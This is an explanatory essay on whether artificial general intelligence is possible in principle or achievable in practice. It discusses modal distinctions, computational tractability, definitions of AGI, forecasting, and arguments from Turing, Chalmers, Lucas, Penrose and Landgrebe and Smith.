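# Whether artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, whether it is achievable in practice, and what the difference means for forecasts

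## What "possible in principle" and "achievable in practice" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. AGI is possible in principle if logic and the laws of nature allow such a machine, whatever it might cost and however long it might take to build. It is achievable in practice if real people can build it with the knowledge, money, computing power and energy that they have or can get. Someone who calls AGI "possible" or "impossible" may mean in principle or in practice, and evidence that nearly settles one question can be almost useless for answering the other.

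In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave two examples of things that are possible in principle but not achievable in practice. He wrote that it is "possible in principle to build a stainless-steel ladder to the moon", and also to write out, in alphabetical order, every intelligible English conversation of less than a thousand words. He was criticizing a common habit among philosophers of assuming unlimited engineering ability in a thought experiment and then drawing conclusions from it.

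The list of conversations is a clearer example than the ladder, because a critic could reply that a steel ladder of that length would fail under its own weight and is therefore physically impossible. No law of physics stops anyone from writing down one more conversation, but there are too many to write them all down. If a speaker had only two sensible choices for each next word, there would be roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations of about a thousand words, which is more than 10³⁰⁰. The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms.

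### Four claims, and a fifth about routes

"Possible" covers a range of claims, and it helps to line them up from weakest to strongest.

| Claim about a thing | What has to allow it | An example that passes here and fails in the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | Logic | Travel faster than light |
| Physically possible | Logic and the laws of nature | Dennett's list of conversations |
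| Achievable in practice | All that, plus the knowledge and resources people have or can get | A flight from London to New York in under an hour, if the deadline is tomorrow |
| Feasible by a date | All that, plus a deadline | |

"Possible in principle" covers the top two rows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) supplies both travel examples: a law of nature rules out travel faster than light, whereas an hour-long Atlantic crossing is out of reach only because engineers have not built planes that fast. It also explains why the claims nest. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and philosophers can define a narrower kind of possibility by considering only the worlds that meet some condition. Each row of the table adds a condition and so leaves fewer worlds. If the bottom row includes a world with a given machine, so does every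 row above it. The reverse does not hold, because an added condition may remove every world that contains the machine. So AGI by 2040 can never be more likely than AGI at all.

"Possible" can also mean only that the evidence doesn't rule something out, a sense the table doesn't cover. "Fred may have stolen the book" uses this sense, and "AGI may be possible" often means no more than that. Before chemists had done the work, nobody could have ruled out by reasoning alone that gold has atomic number 78, but on the view that the philosopher Saul Kripke made standard, gold could not have had any number but 79. Being able to imagine an AGI, or having failed to find a contradiction in the idea, is therefore weak support for the claim that one could exist.

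Some claims are about only one route to AGI, meaning a particular way of building it, such as enlarging today's language models. If one route works, AGI is achievable in practice and therefore possible in principle. But showing that one route fails does not rule out AGI as a whole, because that would require an argument covering every route, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### Computable and tractable

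Computer science has a mathematical version of the distinction between principle and practice. A problem is computable if some program would solve it given enough time and memory. It is tractable if the time and memory required grow at a manageable rate as the problem gets bigger, and intractable otherwise. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, complained that philosophers had absorbed the theory of what is computable but largely ignored the theory of what is tractable, even though almost every problem people want to solve is computable.

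Computer scientists usually count a method as efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size n, such as n². They count it as inefficient if the steps grow exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. Take a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, a speed that supercomputers first reached in 2022:

| Problem size n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
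| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | far less than a second |
| 60 | 3,600 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about a second |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | more than 10²⁷⁵ years |

The n² method finishes the largest of these problems in a trillionth of a second. Better hardware hardly helps the 2ⁿ method. Because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, a computer a thousand times faster raises the largest problem it can solve in a second only from n = 60 to n = 70. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* recounts that this is why the computer scientist Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that difficulty of this kind is a property of the function itself.

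Aaronson takes an example from a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. The problem is to decide whether a given mathematical statement has a proof of n symbols or fewer. A computer can do this by checking all 2ⁿ strings of symbols, so the problem is computable. But if n is 1,000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search ends. Gödel also saw that a much quicker method might exist and that ruling one out would be hard. His question grew into the P versus NP problem, which is still open. Most theorists assume that no such method exists, but none has proved it. The slowness of one method thus doesn't settle whether the problem can be solved quickly, much as the failure of one approach to AGI doesn't settle whether AGI is achievable in practice.

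The line between polynomial and exponential is also only a rough guide to which methods are practical. A method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential, but on any input of realistic size it would finish sooner than one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Aaronson defends the line on empirical grounds. Polynomial methods have turned out to be practical, and exponential ones impractical, so often that theorists became comfortable equating "polynomial" with "practical" and "exponential" with "impractical".

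### The distinction in 1950 and 1955

The founders of artificial intelligence already distinguished what is possible in principle from what is achievable in practice. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which gave the field its name, proposed a two-month study by ten people, based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it. It also made a practical claim that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including language and concept formation, in a single summer. If the group had made no such advance, the practical claim would have been refuted, but the conjecture could still have been true.

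The proposal also discusses tractability. If a machine can check answers to a problem, it can solve the problem by trying every possible answer in order. McCarthy and colleagues dismissed this as inefficient and asked for a theory of how complex a calculation has to be. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but thought the larger obstacle was people's inability to write the programs.

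Five years earlier the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, had kept the two questions further apart. Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", not how the computers then available would do. His central premise was universality, meaning that a single digital computer, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program, can mimic any machine that moves in steps between distinct states. So if any such machine could play the game well, a digital computer could too. Universality doesn't establish whether any of them could, and Turing spent much of the paper answering people who thought not. He also quotes a 1949 passage in which Douglas Hartree uses the phrase "possible in principle"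 when wondering whether electronic equipment might be made to think for itself.

Turing presented his forecast separately, as a belief. In about fifty years, he wrote, people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, held about 165,000 binary digits, so his forecast required a six-thousandfold increase. He expected engineers to achieve that and, like the Dartmouth group after him, thought programming would be the main difficulty. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years would produce roughly 10⁹ digits, which would be enough if they never had to discard anything. Turing wanted a faster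 method than writing the adult program by hand, and suggested writing a simple program modeled on a child's mind and then educating it. His argument that such a machine is possible doesn't depend on either method.

No program had met Turing's standard in unrestricted conversation by 2000, the date he predicted. Language models met it about a quarter of a century later. The delay did not weaken the argument about imaginable computers, because a missed deadline is evidence about difficulty. It can count against possibility only indirectly, if serious attempts keep failing in ways that nothing else explains.

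### Why AGI needs a definition first

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game with rules. "Is AGI possible?" also needs a more precise replacement, because people use the term for different things. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that such a system is not really general, because the description leaves out physical tasks such as walking. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) deliberately excludes physical tasks and distinguishes human-level AI from economically valuable AI. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), DeepMind researchers compared nine definitions in 2023 and concluded that AGI need not be conscious. They also concluded that it need not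 be deployed, because legal or safety concerns might keep a capable system off the market.

Whether AGI is possible can depend on how it is defined. If AGI had to be conscious, and consciousness required living tissue, no digital computer could be an AGI, even one that did every job as well as a person.

Defining AGI as human-level performance in cognitive tasks still leaves room for disagreement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that such a definition does not specify which tests to use, how to combine the scores, or what counts as success, so whoever claims to have built AGI can choose all three. This is one reason some people could announce in 2026 that AGI had arrived while others looked at the same systems and disagreed.

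Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, fills in the missing parts. In his notation, AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B) means that a system A counts as an AGI relative to a family of tasks T, a distribution μ that gives the probability of each task, a measure of performance Π, and a resource budget B. The budget limits computation, memory, the number of training samples, time and the use of outside tools. Nine conditions make up the full definition. The basic one, breadth, is:

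P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn at random from μ

The system has to score at least θ on a randomly drawn task with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Suppose θ is the score of a typical professional and δ is 5%. A system that reaches θ on 98% of office tasks passes if μ contains only office tasks. If one task in ten is instead of an unfamiliar kind on which the system reaches θ 60% of the time, its overall rate drops to 94.2%, below the required 95%, and it fails, although the system itself has not changed.

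Majumdar concludes that a date for AGI has no formal meaning unless the forecaster specifies the tasks and how to judge them. He is right, and forecasters can fix this by specifying both. His wording is sometimes stronger than his proofs. He writes that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can change whether a system counts as AGI, but the proof relies on changes larger than δ, the failure rate the definition tolerates.

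If the tasks, their mix and the standard stay fixed, the budget B determines which question is being asked. If B may be any finite amount, however large, the question is whether AGI is possible in principle. If B is what a company or a government could pay for, the question is whether AGI is achievable in practice. If B is what they will be able to pay for by 2035, the question is whether AGI is achievable by then. A program that needed 10⁶⁰ operations to answer an email could show that AGI is possible in principle, but it would have no practical use.

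The budget covers the resources a system uses while it learns and works, but not those people use to discover how to build it. An AGI that could run on a laptop would still be out of reach if nobody could work out how to write it. Achievability in practice therefore depends on both amounts, and either can be too large to supply even when the other is small.

### Forecasts and the probability of "never"

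A single year is a poor way to state a forecast. Turing wrote "about fifty years" without attaching a probability, so readers can't tell whether thirty or eighty would have surprised him. A better forecast spreads probability over dates and reserves some for "never". For example, someone might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100, with 10% for later dates and 10% for never.

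"Never" is a wider category than "impossible". AGI might never be built because the laws of nature rule it out, or because it is like the items on Dennett's list, which those laws allow but which are beyond anyone's means. People might also be able to build AGI but decide against it, or a disaster might stop them. A forecaster who is certain that AGI is possible in principle can therefore still assign substantial probability to "never".

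Leaving out "never" changes the other numbers. If the same forecaster has to assume that AGI will arrive eventually, the 50% for 2045 becomes 50 out of 90, or about 56%. Someone who puts more than half of the probability on "never" has no median year for AGI unless they are asked to assume that it will arrive.

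## Theoretical arguments about whether any machine could have general intelligence

The human brain is an existence proof of general intelligence, meaning an actual case which shows that such a thing can exist. It is not an existence proof of AGI, because a brain might work in some way that no machine could copy. The main argument that AGI is possible in principle tries to rule that out:

1. The brain is a physical system, and its physical activity produces intelligent behavior.
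2. A computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical system as closely as anyone likes.
3. A computer could therefore simulate a brain closely enough to respond to questions and problems as a person would.
4. A machine that did this across most or all cognitive tasks would be an AGI.

Step 4 is true by definition, and step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Someone who believes that a non-physical mind controls the brain can reject step 1. Most of the debate is about step 2, which goes well beyond Turing's result about universal machines. Turing was writing about machines that jump between distinct states, but the voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain seem to vary smoothly.

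### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

The physicist David Deutsch stated a strong version of step 2 as a principle of physics in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). Under this principle, a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system, including anything people could experiment on. The simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the system. Working by finite means requires each step of the computation to involve only a finite part of the machine and follow a rule with a finite description.

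According to what philosophers now call the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a computer can reproduce the behavior of everything in nature. The older Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward in 1936, is about mathematics. It holds that a Turing machine (an idealized digital computer with unlimited memory) can compute anything that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. It leaves open whether a computer can reproduce everything in nature.

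Deutsch called his principle an empirical assertion and compared it to the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute either one directly, but physicists would give up the principle if a well-tested theory contradicted it. Such a theory might predict a device that can determine whether any given computer program will ever finish running, which no Turing machine can do. Deutsch saw nothing illogical in such a device, and no reason to assume in advance that physical processes are limited to what algorithms can compute.

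Deutsch did prove that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. A classical system has a continuous range of possible states, and a Turing machine cannot match them all because its possible inputs are countable. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and showed that it could perfectly simulate any system with a finite number of independent quantum states. Black hole theory limits the number of distinguishable states that fit inside a given surface, which gives some reason to think that every object of limited size is such a system. But the principle is still a conjecture, and Deutsch wrote that whether nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better.

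The argument for AGI requires only that a computer can simulate a brain, and the simulation need not be perfect. A person with a slight fever can still think, although the extra heat disturbs the motion of every molecule in the brain. The simulation also doesn't need a quantum computer. Deutsch's machine computes no function that a Turing machine can't, so an ordinary computer could produce the same results, though perhaps extremely slowly. Step 2 would fail only if the brain contained a process that no computer can calculate, intelligence depended on that process, and no approximation were good enough. Nobody has found such a process. The argument is therefore strong, though not a proof, and it addresses only whether AGI is possible in principle.

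### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses the same idea to support a forecast. He defines "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "emulation" as a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behavior. His premises are that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that emulating it will produce AI. He concludes that there will be AI before long unless something prevents it.

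"Before long" means within centuries, which Chalmers considered conservative compared with the decades that enthusiasts were predicting. A "defeater" is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest could be. Chalmers did not count everything that might stop people from creating AI, because the conclusion would then amount to little more than "there will be AI unless something prevents it."

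| Premise | Chalmers's support for it | Question that the support bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The brain is a machine | Every organ appears to consist of parts that interact according to laws | Possible in principle |
| People will have the capacity to emulate it before long | A computer can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely | Possible in principle |
| | Scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines | Achievable in practice, within centuries |
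| Emulating it will produce AI | An emulation would reproduce human patterns of behavior | Possible in principle |

The premise about capacity moves the argument from principle to practice. Even if a computer can simulate microphysics arbitrarily closely, people may never manage to scan a brain in enough detail or pay for the computing. Chalmers supports the premise only by citing the general progress of science and technology, which he says does not seem to have limits. That progress is evidence, but much weaker than the evidence that the brain obeys physical laws.

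In a footnote, Chalmers allows that a shortage of resources might count as a defeater, or might instead show that people never had the capacity in the first place. He thought the choice mattered little for his purposes, but it matters a good deal for a forecast. If a shortage of resources is a defeater, his conclusion could be true in a world where nobody could ever have the resources to build an AI.

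Chalmers was more cautious than the enthusiasts he cited. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. He thought finding the right algorithms would be harder than building the hardware, and he acknowledged that every path to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult.

Chalmers also answered several philosophers who doubted that an emulation would be enough. John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a system could behave exactly like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers avoided this objection by measuring intelligence through behavior, and defining AGI as matching people at cognitive tasks avoids it too. Hubert Dreyfus had argued that human thought does not consist of following symbolic rules. Chalmers replied that the brain could still be another kind of mechanism, such as a network of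 simple connected units, and that people could build that too. He took more seriously the possibility that the brain is influenced by something non-physical that no machine could reproduce. He saw little evidence for this but did not consider the question entirely settled.

Chalmers gives a second argument that does not rely on brain emulation. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. A critic might answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. Either reply would challenge only the claim that people can build AGI within centuries. AGI would still be possible in principle, because a natural process would have assembled a general intelligence from ordinary matter.

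### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

The best-known argument that some human abilities are beyond any computer comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, and it is consistent if no one can derive a contradiction from it. For any such system S, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "This sentence is unprovable in S". If S could prove this sentence, it would have proved a falsehood. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence, and the sentence is true.

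The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied this to minds:

1. Any machine that produces arithmetical truths has a definite set of operations and starting assumptions, so it corresponds to a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
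4. So no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms produces a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine that adds Gödel sentences automatically, without end, corresponds to some formal system and therefore has a sentence it cannot prove. Turing had already objected in 1950 that a person who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas replied that he did not need to, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine has to say which machine, and he would then find that machine's Gödel sentence.

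The standard reply to Lucas is that a person can't assert the Gödel sentence of a system S outright without knowing that S is consistent. Gödel's theorem establishes only that *if* S is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and a machine can prove that conditional statement as well as a person can. If S captures all of a person's reasoning, they have to know that their own reasoning is consistent. But by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If people are such systems, they can't prove theirs either, and their supposed advantage disappears. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes this uncertainty about one's own reasoning as a core objection to the argument.

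Lucas saw the difficulty and gave several answers. He wrote that people do contradict themselves but correct these mistakes when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. He also thought that informal arguments could support people's belief in their own consistency, and that people have to assume it to think at all. But an unavoidable assumption can still be false. Lucas's own example of naive set theory counts against him, because it was deeply embedded in ordinary ways of thinking and turned out to be inconsistent.

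*The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes another reply, by the philosopher Paul Benacerraf. Constructing a Gödel sentence for a system requires understanding the system in detail. If the human mind runs on a program too complicated for people to understand, they may never be able to write down its Gödel sentence, let alone see that it is true. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help.

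The physicist Roger Penrose tried to strengthen the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, he supposes that a formal system F captures his reasoning and derives a contradiction:

1. Penrose knows that his reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F together with the assumption that Penrose is F. On that assumption, F′ is sound too.
3. Penrose can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
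4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. But on the assumption that Penrose is F, F′ captures everything he can work out, so it should be able to.

Penrose concludes that no formal system captures his reasoning. His argument, like Lucas's, depends on self-knowledge, in this case the knowledge in step 1. Chalmers argued in 1995 that assuming people know they are sound leads to a contradiction by itself, so the contradiction doesn't show whether they are machines. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that actual mathematicians make mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Penrose replied that only "unassailable" truths count, not every claim that mathematicians accept. McDermott thought this far too vague, and it is hard to see how anyone could identify the unassailable truths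 without already knowing which beliefs are sound.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) challenges Lucas and Penrose from the opposite direction to the standard reply. It argues that the formula in Gödel's second theorem is stronger than consistency requires, and that standard arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense the mathematician David Hilbert intended. If so, machines aren't barred from verifying their own consistency. This reply is less decisive than the standard one because the Gödel sentence remains unprovable, and Lucas needed only one sentence that a person can see is true but the machine can't prove.

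Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility and so accepted the first, but the incompleteness theorem leaves both open.

AI systems have become very good at finding proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis that De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* dates to November 2026. In *Mathematics and AI* (2026), the computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg calls it undeniable that current models have solved major mathematical problems. These results refute the view that Gödel's theorem rules out creative mathematics by machines, but they don't refute Lucas, who expected machines to outdo people in nearly all respects. A proof that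 a computer has checked is a theorem of some formal system, and Lucas's argument is about a sentence which that system cannot prove. Machines can also help formalize Gödel's own reasoning. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude wrote proofs for a computer-checked development of the subject after a human author had set the strategy and stated the main theorems, though this work does not settle the consistency question either.

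Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their conclusion would not rule out AGI. The ability they say machines lack is narrow, and Lucas grants that it is "a rather niggling, even trivial" one. A machine that matched people at everything except recognizing its own Gödel sentence would still match them across most cognitive tasks. Lucas also uses "machine" in a restricted sense. Near the end of his paper, he allows that a very complicated artificial system might come to have a mind of its own, but says it would then no longer count as a machine. Penrose believes the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but these would still be physical processes, and as Chalmers notes, people might be able to build a device that uses them. At most, Lucas and Penrose would show that such a device could not be an ordinary computer.

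### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

More recently, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the thesis of their earlier book that AGI is impossible, not merely distant or difficult. Their argument is not about logic or a special power of the mind. They are materialists who hold that the brain is a physical system, but they think it is of a kind that rules out AGI.

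Landgrebe and Smith distinguish *logic systems*, whose behavior people can capture in explicit equations, from *complex systems*. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings without settling into equilibrium, depends on its context, and has no stable set of possible states. Its parts depend on one another, and several forces act on them at once. A person living in a natural and social environment is an example. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people can model complex systems only partially and approximately, so no program can reproduce these systems' behavior. They stress that faster hardware would not help, because it would not supply the missing model.

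The mathematical core of their argument is a property called ergodicity. Take a quantity X that changes randomly over time, such as the wealth of a gambler. There are two ways to average it. One is to follow a single gambler for a very long time (the time average). The other is to average over all the possible gamblers at once (the ensemble average, E[X]). The process is ergodic if the two agree:

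(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X], as T → ∞

A process is non-ergodic if the time average never settles, or if it settles at a value other than E[X] for a nonzero share of gamblers. A single gambler's experience then depends on where they started and what has happened to them so far.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average growth factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake. That is a growth factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, for each round, so the typical player loses about 5% a round. Someone who starts with $100 can expect the following:

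| Rounds played | Average wealth over all players | Wealth of the median player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | about $0.52 |

After 100 rounds only about 14% of players are ahead, and a tiny number of enormous fortunes keep the average up. The average would almost always be a very bad prediction of a particular player's result.

From here Landgrebe and Smith move to machine learning. A developer trains a model by making its average error on n past examples small:

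R̂ₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. The developer hopes the model will do equally well on new examples. Statistical theory supports that hope if the new examples come from the same fixed distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the distribution a model encounters in use always differs from the one it learned from. In that case, a small error on past data doesn't guarantee a small error on new data, and nobody can collect an adequate sample of what intelligence produces.

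Their argument has a gap here, because a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn. For example, a bag might hold two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it forever. The ensemble average is 50% heads, but the time average is either 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's own definition. Yet if four of the first five tosses are heads, the odds are 729 to 1 that the coin is the one that favors heads. The gamble is just as easy to learn. Anyone could work out the two multipliers and their probabilities from a few hundred recorded rounds, then use them to calculate the average result and the typical one.

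Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this, warning that the gamble does not generalize because real complex systems lack recurrent patterns. But their argument then depends on the absence of patterns, which does not follow from non-ergodicity and needs separate evidence. They call all organisms and all of inanimate nature "complex", and scientists have found many recurrent patterns in both. They also accept that language models have a mostly correct model of syntax, which is one product of human intelligence.

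When conditions change, the theorem that would guarantee good results no longer applies, but the results may still be good. How much they suffer depends on what has changed and on whether the system can keep learning after its initial training. A warning about changing conditions is useful to anyone who relies on a trained model, but it does not prove that every possible learning system must fail.

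### Their objections to the simulation argument

A computer that could simulate a brain would not need to learn intelligence from past data. Landgrebe and Smith therefore have to answer the simulation argument, and they raise three objections to it.

Landgrebe and Smith object that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that modern physics does not support it because physicists have only incomplete models of nature outside artificial or idealized settings. They are right that it is a conjecture, as Deutsch himself said. But gaps in physicists' models are not evidence that nature does things no computer could calculate. Landgrebe and Smith name no uncomputable process in the brain, and they say they are not claiming that a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable once known. Their objection makes the simulation argument slightly less certain but gives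 no reason to think its conclusion is false.

Their objection about missing data is stronger. In quantum mechanics, the equation for how a closed system changes over time is U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H describes the energies and interactions of its parts. Applying it to a brain would require knowing H, the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and the environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has this information or any way of measuring it. The objection can also be made in principle, although Landgrebe and Smith do not press this version. Measurement cannot in general reveal a system's full quantum state, so an exact copy of a particular brain may be physically impossible.

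An AGI needs only a starting state from which intelligent behavior follows, not an exact copy of someone's brain. Billions of human brains, all different, produce intelligent behavior, which suggests that a great many such states exist. An AGI also doesn't have to keep matching any one brain over time. Landgrebe and Smith argued in their book that approximate models of complex systems are bound to fail because their errors grow exponentially. These errors ruin long-range weather forecasts, but a weather model that has diverged from the actual weather still produces realistic storms. Similarly, an emulated brain that soon had different thoughts from the original could still be intelligent.

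Landgrebe and Smith might answer that small departures can do harm, since they observe that intoxication and psychiatric illness show how easily a partial disturbance impairs the brain. Those cases show that some details matter, but not that all of them do, and neuroscientists would have to work out which ones to keep. If that proves too hard, brain emulation will fail as a route to AGI because people lack the knowledge, not because it is physically impossible.

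Landgrebe and Smith's remaining objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. It would follow one path of a non-ergodic system and face the same forecasting problem as before. This is true, but people don't have a reliable predictive model of their whole environment either, and an AGI only has to match people. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. If an exact simulation responded as the brain does, it would have that ability too.

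Landgrebe and Smith discuss one other theoretical argument for AGI, and their criticism of this one succeeds. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain arbitrarily closely. Some people infer that a big enough network could represent intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem does not show that training on finite data would ever find the right network, and that it covers only a fixed function on a fixed domain. People have thus treated another result about what is possible in principle as a claim about what is achievable in practice.

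### Impossible in principle or in practice?

Landgrebe and Smith describe their thesis that no machine will ever achieve AGI as modal and universal. Yet when they compare it with the simulation argument, they say that simulability in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. They also accept that the theoretical arguments for AGI establish "in-principle computational adequacy". Since they are also materialists, they thereby concede nearly everything the simulation argument was meant to show. On the ladder of claims from "logically possible" to "feasible by a date", they reject the claim that AGI is achievable in practice, for anyone, at any time.

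That would still be a very strong claim. It covers every route and every century, so it needs either a proof or an exhaustive survey of the ways in which people might build an AGI. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of Landgrebe and Smith's book by a computer scientist, finds neither. Rapaport distinguishes two things that they might mean when they write that people "cannot" model complex systems:

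- **The epistemic "cannot".** No currently known mathematical method can do it.
- **The logical "cannot".** No mathematical method could ever do it.

According to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical "cannot" but support only the epistemic one. In the book, they compare their result to the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. That proof shows that such an algorithm would lead to a contradiction, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof for models of complex systems. They write that such models would require a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and that leading figures in the field, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, ruled this out. Rapaport replies that early hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

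The 2026 paper does not close this gap. In it, Landgrebe and Smith write that they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as a whole. This belief about the limits of human ability could be true, but a century of failure to find the mathematics would not establish it, and neither does their formal account of ergodicity. Rapaport's reply is also limited, because the fact that someone could always invent new mathematics does little to show that anyone will.

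### Does AGI need a model of the brain?

Landgrebe and Smith's argument would matter much less if people could build an AGI without modeling a brain. Their book says that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. Rapaport rejects this. He distinguishes *simulating* a behavior, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, from *emulating* it, which means going through the same internal steps. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods, and a person who only wants the list sorted will not care which one ran. He argues that most AI researchers want to reproduce what intelligence does and don't need to reproduce how a brain does it.

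An AGI doesn't have to reproduce any particular person's outputs. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who thinks that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. They may well be right that the method they consider would fail, but another could work, as rockets did for reaching the moon.

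Rapaport also questions the standard of accuracy that Landgrebe and Smith set for machines. They wrote that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides, which is unattainable in traffic. Human drivers have no such proof, and they crash. Rapaport suggests judging the cars by whether they have fewer serious accidents than people do. The same applies to conversation. Landgrebe and Smith counted it as a failure when a machine misses a pun or answers a cry for help with a routine question, but people do both, especially under pressure.

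Rapaport takes this further with an idea from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that every model must leave things out. A model that ignored nothing would overwhelm its user with detail. A balloonist can fly without tracking each molecule of gas, and would fly worse while trying to. People get by in a non-ergodic world with rough, incomplete models that they revise as they go. If that is enough for a person, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why it could never be enough for a machine. As materialists, they cannot answer that the human mind has some non-physical advantage.

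They could answer that machines learn in the wrong way. They argue that a person can respond sensibly to something new, whereas a trained model depends on its training data, and that no data could teach it the practical skills people exercise without conscious thought. This may be true of some systems, but it does not by itself rule out machines that keep learning or that combine learning with other methods. In 2023, Rapaport suggested, among other things, joining machine learning to hand-written programs for common sense, and raising a machine from "childhood" among people, as Turing had proposed.

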